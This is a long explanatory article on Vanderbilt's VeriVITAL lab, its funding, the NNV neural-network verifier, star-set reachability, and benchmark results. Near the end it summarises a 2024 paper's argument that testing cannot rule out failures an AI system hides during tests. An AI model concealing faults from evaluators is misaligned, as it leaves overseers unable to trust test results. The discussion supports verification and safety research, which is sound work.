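# The VeriVITAL lab at Vanderbilt University: neural network verification, NNV and VNN-COMP

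## The laboratory, its history and its funding

VeriVITAL, the Verification and Validation for Intelligent and Trustworthy Autonomy Laboratory, is a research group at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, Tennessee, directed by the computer scientist Taylor T. Johnson. The group writes software that tries to prove how a neural network, or a machine controlled by one, will behave for every input in a given set. Its main program is NNV, the Neural Network Verification tool, and its members help run VNN-COMP, a yearly competition between such programs.

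Most engineers check software by running it on some inputs and looking at the results. With a neural network, this leaves many possible inputs unchecked. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256^784 forms, a number with almost 1,900 digits. A network that handles a million of these pictures correctly may still fail on a nearly identical one. Verification tries to cover the whole set of possible inputs at once.

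### The basic ideas, in one heated room

A thermostat might turn a room's heater on when the temperature falls to 18 °C and off when it reaches 22 °C. While the heater is on, the temperature T rises towards 30 °C, roughly as dT/dt = k(30 − T). While it is off, T falls towards 10 °C, as dT/dt = k(10 − T). A system like this, which combines continuous change with sudden switches between modes (here, heater on and heater off), is called a hybrid system. Researchers usually describe one as a hybrid automaton, which consists of the modes, an equation for each, and the conditions for switching between them.

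A specification is a precise statement to prove, consisting of a set of inputs or starting states and a condition on what follows from them. Here it might be that a room starting anywhere between 19 and 21 °C, with the heater on or off, never gets hotter than 23 °C. A tester would try individual starting temperatures, such as 19.5, 20 and 20.7 °C, and check whether the room stays within the limit. Formal verification means proving, by mathematics or exhaustive computation, that the system meets the specification for all of the infinitely many allowed starts.

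One way to do so is to compute the reachable set, which is every state the system can reach from the allowed starting states. For this room, the set runs from 18 to 22 °C, all below 23 °C, so the specification holds.

Exact reachable sets often take too much computation to find, and for many systems they can't be computed at all. Verifiers therefore use an over-approximation, a set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly more, such as 17.5 to 22.5 °C. This still proves that the room stays within the limit of 23 °C. If the limit were 22.3 °C, the room would still stay within it, but the over-approximation would extend above it, so the verifier could only return "unknown".

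A method is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question put to it. Reasoning with the loose temperature range is sound, because the range leaves out nothing that can happen, but it is not complete. Testing can find a violation, though no number of clean runs adds up to a proof. (And a proof only ever covers the model. If somebody opens a window and the equations have no window in them, the guarantee is gone.)

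The same ideas apply to a neural network, with inputs in place of starting temperatures and outputs in place of later ones. In a workshop talk, *Neural Network Verification for Robustness of Malware Classifiers* (2024), Johnson used a toy network with three inputs, two outputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons each. The specification was that no input from a bounded set may produce an output in a forbidden rectangle. Johnson showed 8,000 outputs from random inputs, as in testing, beside the exact reachable set, a union of 1,250 flat-sided shapes.

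The pieces come from the network's activation function, the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so each neuron has two cases. Forty-nine neurons allow up to 2^49 combinations, or about 560 trillion. This network produced only 1,250 pieces, but the number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Johnson noted that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning no fast general method is known. Wrapping all the pieces in one simple shape takes less computation, but that shape may overlap the rectangle even when the true set does not.

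### Johnson's path and HyST

Johnson worked on hybrid systems before neural networks. According to his October 2025 CV, he finished a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois in 2013, with Sayan Mitra as adviser. His dissertation dealt with proving safety properties of networks of hybrid automata for any number of automata at once. Passel, a program from that period, proved safe separation between aircraft in air traffic control protocols.

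Johnson was an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Arlington from 2013 to 2016. He spent the summers of 2014 and 2015 at the Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, working with Steven Drager and Stanley Bak on verifying hybrid systems. One product of this work was HyST (Hybrid Source Transformer), which Bak, Sergiy Bogomolov and Johnson demonstrated at a hybrid systems conference in April 2015.

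Before HyST, several research groups had written verifiers for hybrid automata, each with its own input language. A thermostat model written for SpaceEx had to be retyped for Flow* or dReach, which risked errors and made it hard to compare the verifiers on the same problem. HyST takes a model in SpaceEx's format (or another interchange format) and translates it for Flow*, dReach, HyComp, HyCreate or MathWorks' Simulink/Stateflow. Because HyST uses a common intermediate form, supporting another verifier takes only one more translator, whereas direct translation would need one for every pair.

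HyST can also transform a model while translating it, for instance by splitting one mode into two to keep the verifier's over-approximation tighter. A researcher can implement such a transformation once in HyST and try it on several verifiers without changing their code.

The lab has remained concerned with shared formats. According to Vanderbilt University's *NNV Design Studio* page, NNV relies on HyST for systems with a feedback loop and on a sister program, nnmt, to convert neural networks between formats. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) lists support for ONNX, a common file format for networks, and VNN-LIB, the standard format for specifications, among the improvements in NNV's second version. VNN-COMP depends on both formats.

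Johnson moved to Vanderbilt in August 2016 and became an associate professor in 2021. Work on NNV began in 2018. His CV of October 2025 also lists him as associate dean for graduate education in Vanderbilt's College of Connected Computing and director of graduate studies in computer science. ICONS's *T Johnson* page still lists him as associate chair of the department, but the CV shows that post ending in 2025. The computer science department was to be among the first units to join the new college, from July 2025, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt names technology visionary Matthew Johnson-Roberson as its first dean* (2025).

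The lab works within the older Institute for Software Integrated Systems, which dates from 1998. In September 2026 the institute became the Institute for Convergent Software Integrated Systems, or ICONS. According to ICONS's *About Us* page, the name changed because the systems it studies mix disciplines.

### Who pays for the work

In his CV, Johnson reports about $34.45 million in sponsored research since 2013, which is the total value of the projects, not the lab's share. The listed awards add up to the same figure at face value, with about $29.97 million from projects with Johnson as co-investigator and $4.48 million from projects with him as a principal investigator. Three of the shared projects account for $27.6 million. The largest, a Defense Department centre for the security of cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical machinery), had investigators at Vanderbilt, Berkeley,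 MIT and the University of Texas at Dallas.

Johnson puts his share as sole investigator at about $2.5 million. His CV doesn't show how funding for the shared projects was split, so the lab's actual income must be above that and is probably far below the $34 million total. That total is also slightly too high, since it adds up only if it includes a $240,000 award from the Semiconductor Research Corporation that Vanderbilt turned down over intellectual property terms.

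The main awards are these, with dates and amounts from the CV:

| Funder and programme | Dates | Whole award | Johnson's role | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, Young Investigator | 2016–2019 | $357,564 | Sole investigator | Reusable verification of cyber-physical systems |
| Air Force, Young Investigator | 2018–2021 | $437,469 | Sole investigator | The same, with more understandable results |
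| Air Force, Trusted AI Challenge | 2021–2023 | $200,000 | Sole investigator | Properties that compare several runs of a learned system |
| NSF, research initiation | 2015–2017 | $174,634 | Sole investigator | Safe upgrades of cyber-physical systems |
| NSF, two awards on development tools | 2015–2022 | $746,910 | Principal investigator | Finding faults in the software engineers design such systems with |
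| NSF 2220401 | 2022–2025 | $750,000 | Principal investigator | Verifying networks for medical imaging |
| NSF 2220426 | 2022–2025 | $100,000 | Principal investigator | Preparing NNV for industrial use |
| Defense Department, Science of Security | 2017–2022 | $14,750,000 | Co-investigator | Security of cyber-physical systems |
| DARPA, Assured Autonomy | 2018–2023 | $7,200,000 | Co-investigator | Assurance for systems with learned parts |
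| DARPA, ANSR | 2023–2027 | $5,673,000 | Co-investigator | Assurance for neurosymbolic systems |
| NSA, Science of Security | 2023–2026 | $750,000 | Co-investigator | Better malware classifiers |
| Office of Naval Research | 2018–2021 | $640,000 | Co-investigator | Verifying direct-current power networks |

Johnson won the first of two Air Force Young Investigator awards at Arlington in 2016, but had to compete again from Vanderbilt for the second because of contractual problems. Johnson's CV lists the 2016 award as running to 2019, while Johnson's homepage lists it as ending in 2017, so the Air Force may not have paid all of it.

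The CV lists $750,000 and $100,000 for the two NSF (National Science Foundation) awards of 2022. These are the maximum amounts the NSF call for proposals allowed for Track I and Track II projects, respectively. The match makes the figures plausible but doesn't confirm how much NSF paid.

Award 2220401 pays for work on networks that process medical scans. The first difficulty is deciding what to prove. For a network that gives a picture a single label, a natural specification is local robustness, which means that the label stays the same under small changes to the picture. A network that outlines a lesion or generates an image gives an answer for every pixel. In *Generative Neural Network Verification in Medical Imaging Analysis*, Johnson, Oguz and colleagues (2024) set out to write specifications for such tasks, infer some of them automatically, and build methods for proving or refuting them.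 The project is concerned more with networks that add features the patient does not have than with attackers. Johnson and colleagues describe it as the first to apply formal verification to the outlining of structures in medical images.

The Department of Energy provides a small part of the lab's funding. Anne Tumlin, a doctoral student, won one of the department's graduate fellowships in 2024, worth about $500,000 according to the CV. Krell Institute's *Anne Tumlin* page lists Johnson as Tumlin's adviser. Tumlin and colleagues thank the department for award DE-SC0025528, which is most likely the fellowship, since the CV lists no other money from the department. They also thank the NSF for grant 2325416, which is not in Johnson's list and may belong to a co-author.

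Very little of the lab's funding comes from industry. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, the language the lab uses to write NNV, gave $32,000 in 2018 for research on testing design software. The chip company NVIDIA gave hardware worth $4,000 in 2014. Johnson also names Toyota as a past supporter but gives no amount. In December 2017 he founded Verivital LLC to commercialise the group's results and consult on them, and he is still its chief technology officer.

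### DARPA and the ALC toolchain

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has paid for the work closest to NNV. Its Assured Autonomy programme funded a Vanderbilt project, Assurance-Based Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC), from April 2018 to January 2023. Gabor Karsai led it, with Johnson, Xenofon Koutsoukos and Ted Bapty as co-investigators. The project built a toolchain, a set of connected programs for modelling an autonomous vehicle, collecting data, training, testing and verifying its neural networks, and assembling evidence that the whole system was safe. Johnson, Bapty and Karsai co-wrote a 2019 paper on this style of design, *Model-Based Design for CPS with Learning-Enabled Components*.

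Johnson's group supplied verification. On the project's site, Vanderbilt describes the task as estimating the possible outputs of a learned component, as polygons, from bounds on its inputs. The lab also computed reachable sets while a vehicle was moving, to determine where it could safely go next. It used these for runtime assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a trusted backup when safety is threatened. The lab used NNV for the offline part, and the programme's site offered the tool to other teams as a "design studio". Its examples included adaptive cruise control, emergency braking and networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft.

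DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) programme funds the successor project under contract FA8750-23-C-0518. Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules or logic. Karsai again leads the project. The contract runs to February 2027 and is also one of the grants that support NNV3.

### Former members

Several people who developed the lab's methods now run related research elsewhere. Hoang-Dung Tran, who received his doctorate in 2020, did much of the work on star sets, the geometric shapes central to NNV, and was first author of the paper that introduced the tool. He left to become an assistant professor at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, and he and Johnson jointly led the NSF project on NNV's industrial use. Weiming Xiang, a postdoctoral researcher in the group until 2019, was first author of its early work on computing the reachable sets of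 neural networks. He moved to Augusta University, where Johnson's homepage lists him as an associate professor.

Luan Viet Nguyen wrote a dissertation on specifications for cyber-physical systems and is an assistant professor at the University of Dayton. Omar Beg, at the University of Texas Permian Basin, applied reachability analysis to power electronics. Joel Rosenfeld, a mathematician at the University of South Florida, works on recovering the equations of a system from its recorded motion. Khaza Anuarul Hoque worked on verification for aerospace systems during a short stay in 2016, then held a research fellowship at Oxford, and is now an assistant professor at the University of Missouri. Johnson listed these posts in 2025, and some may be out of date. One entry in the CV lists Andrew Sogokon, who studied whether hybrid systems eventually reach a desired state, at the University of Southampton,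 but Johnson's 2024 talk lists him at Lancaster.

Others went to companies. Xiaodong Yang, who developed ways to repair unsafe networks using reachable sets, joined Visa Research. By 2024, Patrick Musau was at Google and Neelanjana Pal was at MathWorks. Diego Manzanas Lopez, who led the second version of NNV, stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher after his doctorate in 2022.

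## How NNV proves properties of a neural network

The lab's first method for neural networks resembled testing. In *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) divided the set of allowed inputs into small square cells and ran the network once at the centre of each. They then bounded the maximum sensitivity, their term for the furthest the output could deviate from that result anywhere else in the cell.

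The method bounds how far the network's output can move, working layer by layer. If every input to a layer can move by at most δ, a neuron's weighted sum can move by at most δ times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The method assumes an activation function that never decreases, so the neuron's extreme outputs come from its extreme sums. The largest deviation among the layer's neurons becomes the δ for the next layer. The final bound may be too large, since each layer passes on one worst case for all its neurons, but it is never too small. A box of that size around each tested output therefore contains every output that its cell of inputs can produce, and together the boxes over-approximate the reachable set.

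Xiang and colleagues tried this on a network that predicts the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its two joints. They trained it on angles between 75 and 105 degrees, then checked whether its predictions stayed inside a given rectangle for all angles between 60 and 120. With cells of radius 0.05 radians, some boxes stuck out of the rectangle, so the answer was "uncertain". They tested 5,000 random inputs and found no violation, but this didn't prove the property. Reducing the radius to 0.02 did, because all the boxes then fitted inside the rectangle.

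Smaller cells are practical here only because the arm has just two inputs. If each of n inputs ranges over an interval of length 1, the method needs ⌈1/(2δ)⌉^n cells. With δ = 0.1, that is 25 cells for two inputs, almost 10 million for ten, and a 548-digit number for a 784-pixel image.

### Star sets

NNV does without cells. It pushes the whole input set through the network one layer at a time, which requires a way of writing down sets that copes with each layer's arithmetic. In 2019, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, took up the star set, which researchers had already used to verify large linear systems. A star set consists of all points

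x = c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ, where Pα ≤ q.

Here c is the centre, the v's are direction vectors, and the α's are adjustable weights. The matrix P and the vector q define the linear inequalities that limit the weights. For example, a square around the origin has c = (0, 0), v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), with both weights ranging from −1 to 1. Adding the inequality α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1 cuts off a corner. This form can describe any bounded convex shape with flat sides.

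Most of a network's arithmetic is affine, meaning that a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a vector b. Applied to a star, this gives

Wx + b = (Wc + b) + α₁(Wv₁) + … + αₘ(Wvₘ).

The result is exact and is again a star, with a new centre and new directions but the same inequalities. NNV also has an older method based on polyhedra, which repeatedly converts between a list of a shape's sides and a list of its corners. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, name this conversion as one of the main reasons the older method is slow.

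The ReLU is harder to handle because it is not affine. For each neuron, NNV uses linear programming (a standard way to find the extremes of a linear expression under linear inequalities) to find the lowest value l and the highest value u that the neuron's input z can take. If l is at least zero, the ReLU leaves z unchanged, and if u is at most zero, the output is always zero. Both cases are affine, so the star stays exact. The difficulty comes from undecided neurons, whose z can be either positive or negative.

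In exact analysis, NNV splits the star at z = 0 by adding one inequality to each half, and sets the neuron's output to zero in the negative half. Both halves are stars, and NNV passes each through the rest of the network. Since the halves don't depend on each other, several processors can share the work.

The approximate method keeps a single star. It adds a new variable β for the undecided neuron's output, with three inequalities:

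β ≥ 0, β ≥ z, β ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of output against input, the three bounds on a ReLU form a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the function's bent line. A rival method, DeepPoly, keeps only one of the two lower bounds to limit computation, so its set is looser.

### A worked example

Consider a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU neurons, and the output

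y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x).

Plain interval arithmetic tracks each neuron separately. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1.5 and the second's between 0 and 1, so their difference, y, lies between −1 and 1.5. But y could reach 1.5 only if x were 1 in the first neuron and zero or less in the second.

A star rules this out, because both neurons share the same weight. The input set is x = α with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1, and the two neurons receive α + 0.5 and α. Both are undecided, with ranges of [−0.5, 1.5] and [−1, 1]. The approximate method therefore adds two variables and six inequalities:

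β₁ ≥ 0, β₁ ≥ α + 0.5, β₁ ≤ 0.75(α + 1)

β₂ ≥ 0, β₂ ≥ α, β₂ ≤ 0.5(α + 1)

The output y = β₁ − β₂ is largest at α = 0, where β₁ can be 0.75 while β₂ is 0. It is smallest at α = −0.5, where β₁ can be 0 while β₂ is 0.25. The bounds are therefore [−0.25, 0.75].

The exact method cuts the star at α = −0.5 and α = 0. Two neurons with two cases each could give four stars, but one would need α to be both below −0.5 and above 0, so it is empty and NNV drops it. Across the remaining three, as α increases, y stays at 0, then equals α + 0.5 and rises from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 0.5.

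| Method | Bounds on y | Is y ≤ 0.8? | Is y ≤ 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | [−1, 1.5] | Unknown | Unknown |
| Approximate star | [−0.25, 0.75] | Proved | Unknown |
| Exact stars | [0, 0.5] | Proved | Proved |

When the approximate star does not show whether a property holds, NNV tries random inputs to look for a violation. The property y ≤ 0.6 has no violations, so this search would find none and the answer would remain "unknown".

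Exact analysis can also return every input that breaks a property. If the specification were y ≤ 0.4, the middle star would violate it when α + 0.5 > 0.4, which means α > −0.1, and every point in the last star would violate it. Because α still stands for the original input x, the counterexamples are exactly the inputs with x > −0.1.

### The cost of an exact answer

Each undecided neuron can double the number of stars, up to 2^N for N neurons, and NNV has to check each star against the specification. Tran and colleagues point out that the real number is usually far smaller. Many neurons are decided, and many combinations are empty, as in Johnson's toy network. But this isn't guaranteed, and a larger input set makes the problem worse by leaving more neurons undecided.

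The approximate method scales much better. In the worst case, it adds N variables and 3N inequalities to its single star, so its linear programs become larger and slower to solve, but their number doesn't grow exponentially. However, the method is less precise. The extra area in one layer's triangles widens the ranges in the next layer, which makes that layer's triangles bigger too. In a deep network, this error can accumulate until the final set is too large to be useful.

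### Images, videos, graphs and uncertain weights

*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to networks that classify images. In an ImageStar, the centre and the directions are images. For example, if one pixel of a greyscale image may change by up to 2 shades, the centre is the original image, and the single direction is an image with 1 at that pixel and 0 everywhere else. The direction's weight runs from −2 to 2.

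A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights over the picture and adds up the products. This operation is affine, so NNV can apply the layer to the centre and, without the constant term, to each direction, and get an exact ImageStar. Max pooling, which keeps only the brightest pixel in each small block, causes the same difficulty as the ReLU. If a block contains one pixel of value 4 + α and another of value 3, which pixel is brighter changes at α = −1. The exact method splits the set there, and the approximate method adds a new variable for the maximum.

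Finding the ranges of all the pixels with linear programs can be slow. For a layer of 224 by 224 pixels with 32 channels, Tran and colleagues estimate that it would take about 10 hours if each program takes a hundredth of a second. NNV therefore first computes rough ranges from the limits on the α's alone. These are enough for most pixels, and NNV solves linear programs only for the rest.

Tran and colleagues tested the approximate method on 100 handwritten digits, using sets of images in which the brightest pixels had turned almost black. On a medium-sized network and the largest sets, the method proved that the label stayed correct for 88 digits, compared with 38 for DeepPoly's method. The comparison used the lab's own version of DeepPoly, rewritten inside NNV, so a difference in running time may partly reflect the code. The sets were also small, since on average only about 25 pixels could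 vary, each by less than four shades.

One test used VGG16 and VGG19, two image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters each. Tran and colleagues took pictures of bell peppers and made an altered copy of each that the network misclassified. They then checked whether the network classified every image correctly on a short segment of the line between the original and the copy. At 98% of the way to the copy of one picture, exact analysis found a counterexample, a pepper that VGG19 classified as a strawberry, while the approximate method returned "unknown". Exact analysis sometimes took much longer. In one case halfway along the line, it took 1,770 seconds, compared with 197 for the approximate method.

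These stretches, however, covered at most two ten-millionths of the distance between the two pictures and ran in a single direction. Leaving out the size of the input set makes proofs about networks this large sound more impressive than they are. Tran and colleagues write that they believe all methods, including their own, scale to large networks only for small input sets.

In NNV3, Tumlin and colleagues use one formula for all these sets, x = c + Σ αᵢvᵢ with Pα ≤ q, and change only what c and the v's stand for. They are vectors in an ordinary star, images in an ImageStar, and videos or three-dimensional scans in a VolumeStar. A GraphStar holds numbers attached to the nodes and edges of a graph, such as a power grid, together with a record of which nodes are connected. To add a new kind of data, a developer has to define these objects and the layers that act on them, but can reuse the rest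 of the code.

ModelStar applies the template to the network's weights, which may be slightly off because of faulty hardware or because an engineer rounded them to save memory. Rounding to 8 bits, for instance, can shift a weight by about 0.2% of the range of weights in its layer. If the input is fixed and only one layer is uncertain, that layer's output depends linearly on the weights, so the star for that output is exact. With several uncertain layers, unknown weights multiply unknown values. A star can't express these products exactly, so NNV3 uses an over-approximation.

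### Sampling instead of proving

For some networks, even the approximate star needs too much time or memory. NNV3 also has a mode for these, based on conformal inference, a statistical technique that uses a sample of past errors to bound future ones. Hashemi, Sasaki and other lab members developed this version in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (2025), for networks that label every pixel of an image.

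The method starts from a probability distribution over the allowed inputs. NNV draws inputs from it to train a surrogate, a much smaller network that approximates the original on this input set. It computes the surrogate's reachable set with stars. It then draws a fresh calibration sample, runs both networks on each input, and scores how far apart their outputs are. One of the highest scores becomes the threshold, which sets the size of a box of likely errors. NNV enlarges the surrogate's reachable set by this box to get the estimated set for the original network. NNV only needs to run the original network on the samples, so the method doesn't depend on the network's internal structure.

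Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, write the guarantee with one probability inside another. If R is the estimated set, m the number of calibration samples, and the threshold the ℓ-th smallest score, then

Pr[ Pr[f(x) ∈ R] > 1 − ε ] > 1 − B(1 − ε; ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ),

where B is the cumulative beta distribution. The inner probability, called coverage, is the chance that a new random input gives an output inside R. The outer one, called confidence, allows for an unlucky calibration sample.

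Tumlin and colleagues use 9,230 calibration samples to get 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence. If the threshold is the second-highest score, it is too low for 99.9% coverage only when at most one sample came from the worst 0.1% of errors. The chance of this is 0.999^9230 + 9230 × 0.001 × 0.999^9229, which is just under the 0.1% that 99.9% confidence allows.

Tumlin and colleagues tried the mode on TinyYOLO, a network that finds objects in pictures, with three properties picked at random from the 72 in a VNN-COMP benchmark. All three passed, each taking 111 to 132 seconds on a machine with a graphics processor. They present this as a demonstration that the mode can work on a network of this size, not as a study of how far it scales.

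This guarantee is weaker than a proof. The estimated set may leave out real outputs, so a property can pass even though some allowed input violates it. Up to 0.1% of inputs may produce outputs outside the set, and an attacker would look for those inputs. The percentages also hold only for inputs drawn from the chosen distribution, so the coverage may be lower if real inputs are distributed differently. For each property, there is also up to a 0.1% chance that the calibration sample was misleading and the coverage is below 99.9%. For the three TinyYOLO results together, the confidence is at least 99.7%.

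The conformal mode's guarantee is close in strength to that of ordinary random testing. If 6,905 random inputs all satisfy a property, random testing gives 99.9% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of inputs from the same distribution violate it. The conformal mode also produces an output set, which NNV can check against several output conditions without new samples or pass to a later stage of an analysis as an ordinary star.

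When many pixels may change at once, the surrogate becomes hard to train, and NNV can run out of memory while computing the surrogate's reachable set. Hashemi and colleagues replace the surrogate with what they call a clipping block, which uses a convex shape drawn around sampled outputs. The clipping block needs no training, and the guarantee keeps the same form.

### What a proof covers

A proof using NNV's exact or approximate stars applies to every input in the stated set, but to no others. The VGG19 results cover only particular photographs of peppers and tiny ranges of variation around them, so a new photograph needs a new proof. A proof also establishes only the stated property. Local robustness, for example, doesn't guarantee that the network's original label is correct.

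The mathematics of star sets uses exact real numbers, but computers round their results. ModelStar can allow for rounded weights, but NNV3 doesn't yet model the fixed-point calculations that some devices use to run a network. NNV3 also doesn't yet support attention, the central operation in large language models.

Some researchers nevertheless hope for guarantees about much more capable systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing can't rule out failures that are rare or that an AI system hides during tests, and that developers of dangerous systems should have to supply a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof. Whether an action harms somebody depends on what happens next, so a property of inputs and outputs would rarely be enough, and they also call for a mathematical model of the world. In response to the objection that the world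 may be too complex to model accurately, they argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. The last point is not very convincing, because a model that works inside an AI may be one that no human can check. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable, and suggest proving safety for a range of possible behaviour instead. That would be sound, but as with any over-approximation, a wide enough range could make true properties impossible to prove. They also concede that "harm" is hard to define formally, and consider narrow properties easier early targets, such as proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens.

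## The lab's own experiments on networks and autonomous systems

In the lab's studies described here, the researchers who wrote the tools also chose the networks, the properties and the rival methods. This doesn't make the proofs less valid, but it may make success rates and speed comparisons look better than they would on problems that others chose.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

The lab has tried every major version of NNV on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the system's very large lookup tables. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft, and scores five possible instructions (four turns and "clear of conflict", which means no action is needed). The system chooses the instruction with the lowest score. Property 3 requires that "clear of conflict" not get the lowest score when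 the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

When Tran and colleagues introduced NNV in 2020, its exact method proved property 3 for 42 of the 45 networks and found violations in the other three. The approximate method proved it for 29 of the 42, but took 52 seconds in total, compared with 1,371 for the exact method. Tran and colleagues point out that the exact method was about 21 times faster than Reluplex, an early competing tool. They also report that another, ReluVal, reached an answer for all 45 networks in 416 seconds, less than a third of the exact method's time.

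In September 2026, Tumlin and colleagues ran NNV3 on 20 instances of property 3, with a limit of 900 seconds each. They compared NNV3 with the AI Verification Library, a commercial product from MathWorks.

| Method | Proved | Violated | Unknown | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV3, exact | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| NNV3, approximate | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| MathWorks library | 0 | 3 | 17 | 0 |

The approximate method took 0.69 seconds per instance on average. It proved more than the exact method only because the exact method timed out nine times. Those timeouts are odd, since in 2020 the exact method took at most 399 seconds on any of the 45 networks. Tumlin and colleagues don't explain the difference.

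The MathWorks library was a weak baseline here because it offers only interval bounds for this kind of property. NNV3 also did better on a set of small control networks, where it proved 32 of 50 properties and the library proved 20. It had no such advantage on image networks. On OVAL21, a benchmark of networks that classify small colour photographs, NNV3's approximate method proved none of the 30 properties, found violations of 10, returned "unknown" for 14 and timed out on six. The library also proved none, and found nine violations.

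### Other kinds of network

The first version of NNV handled ordinary layered networks, including image classifiers, as well as networks in feedback loops. In *NNV 2.0*, Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues (2023) added three more types, including recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and keep a memory of earlier steps. They tested three recurrent networks that recognise speakers and proved that small changes to the input did not change the answer in 18 or 19 of the 20 cases for each network.

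The second type is the neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE. A conventional network passes numbers through a fixed series of layers. In a neural ODE, a network gives the rate at which the numbers change, dz/dt = g(z), and a solver uses this equation to compute their values at a chosen time, which are the output. To verify a neural ODE, NNV has to track a whole set of starting values through time, much as it would for the temperature of a heated room.

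Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, tested six handwritten-digit classifiers that contained neural ODEs. They allowed every pixel to change by up to two shades out of 256 and proved that the label would stay the same for 86% to 100% of 50 images, depending on the classifier. Verification took about 29 minutes per image for the largest classifier.

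These classifiers used linear equations, and nonlinear equations were much harder to analyze. For a model of a pole balancing on a moving cart, NNV took 835 seconds to analyze two seconds of motion, while the rival tool JuliaReach took 36. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tried only three to five settings for each rival tool and note that they are not experts in all of these tools, so better settings might widen JuliaReach's lead.

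NNV 2.0 also added support for segmentation networks, which label every pixel. They have so many neurons that the approximate star method may have to solve a great many linear programs. Tran, Pal and colleagues (2021) reduced this work in *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* by solving only some of the programs. The user chooses what share to skip, and NNV uses quick, looser bounds for those. The result is still sound, but the reachable set tends to be larger.

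In the 2023 tests, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues took one picture containing several handwritten digits and brightened 150 random pixels. For one network, they proved that 97.2% of all pixels kept the right label, but blank background, which makes up most of the picture, inflates this figure. The overlap between the correct and verified regions, divided by their combined area, was only 57.8%. According to the *Semantic Segmentation* page of NNV's documentation, even the relaxed method may fail on large networks that label street scenes. The page recommends the sampling mode for these.

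Malware classifiers, the subject of Johnson's 2024 talk, need a different kind of specification. An attacker disguising a malicious program can't change it freely, because it still has to run. Tumlin and colleagues therefore describe a benchmark based on changes that leave the program working, such as adding harmless bytes or altering parts that never execute. They give no results for the benchmark.

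### Weights, videos and fairness

NNV3's other tests cover uncertain weights, video and fairness. To test uncertain weights, Tumlin and colleagues used a digit classifier with five hidden layers and let every weight in one layer shift by up to 0.2% of that layer's range, as rounding to 8 bits can. NNV3 proved that the label stayed correct for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for Certificated-Robust, a rival method. Each method returned "unknown" for the rest. The comparison changed only one layer at a time, although engineers who round a network to 8 bits usually round all its layers.

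The video test used ten four-frame clips of handwritten digits. NNV3 proved seven of them robust when every pixel in every frame could change by one shade, and the same number at two and three shades. Verifying longer or larger videos takes more memory and time.

Tumlin and colleagues tested two small networks for fairness on US census data. Counterfactual fairness means that changing only a sensitive attribute, such as sex, leaves the prediction the same. NNV3 certified this for 89% of people with one network and 87% with the other. Individual fairness also requires the same prediction for people who differ slightly in other ways. As the allowed difference grew to a radius of 0.10, the certified shares fell to 22% and 27%. The time for the slower network rose from under a second to 99 seconds per person. These percentages don't distinguish people for whom NNV3 found unfair treatment from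 those for whom it reached no answer.

Tumlin and colleagues describe all the NNV3 tests as feasibility demonstrations. They kept the tests small so others could repeat them all within several hours, and they acknowledge that specialised tools may do better on particular benchmarks. NNV3 supports neither attention nor autoregressive models, which generate output one piece at a time based on the earlier pieces. Work on transformers, which rely on attention, has begun.

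### A network in a feedback loop

When a neural network controls a machine, its commands affect its later inputs, so the verifier has to analyze the network and the machine together. In 2020, Tran and colleagues did this for a cruise-control network that sets a car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds, using radar readings of the car ahead. In their test, the car ahead suddenly brakes, and for the next five seconds the gap between the cars in metres must stay above 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed in metres per second.

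One control cycle has four steps:

1. NNV starts from a set of possible states. At the beginning, the following car is travelling at 30 to 30.5 metres per second, between 59 and 62 metres behind the other.
2. It works out the readings that these states can produce and passes them through the network as a set. The result is the set of all possible acceleration commands.
3. It feeds the states and commands into the plant model, here the equations of motion of the two cars, and computes every state they can reach in 0.1 seconds.
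4. It checks the new set against the property and starts the next cycle from there. Five seconds take 50 cycles.

The verifier can easily lose precision in step 3. Each command belongs to particular states, since the network should brake harder when the gap is short. If the verifier combines every command with every state, it includes cases where the car is very close but hardly brakes, which may never occur. The next cycle then starts from a set that is too large. If each cycle made the set 5% too wide and these errors compounded, the set would be more than 11 times too wide after 50 cycles.

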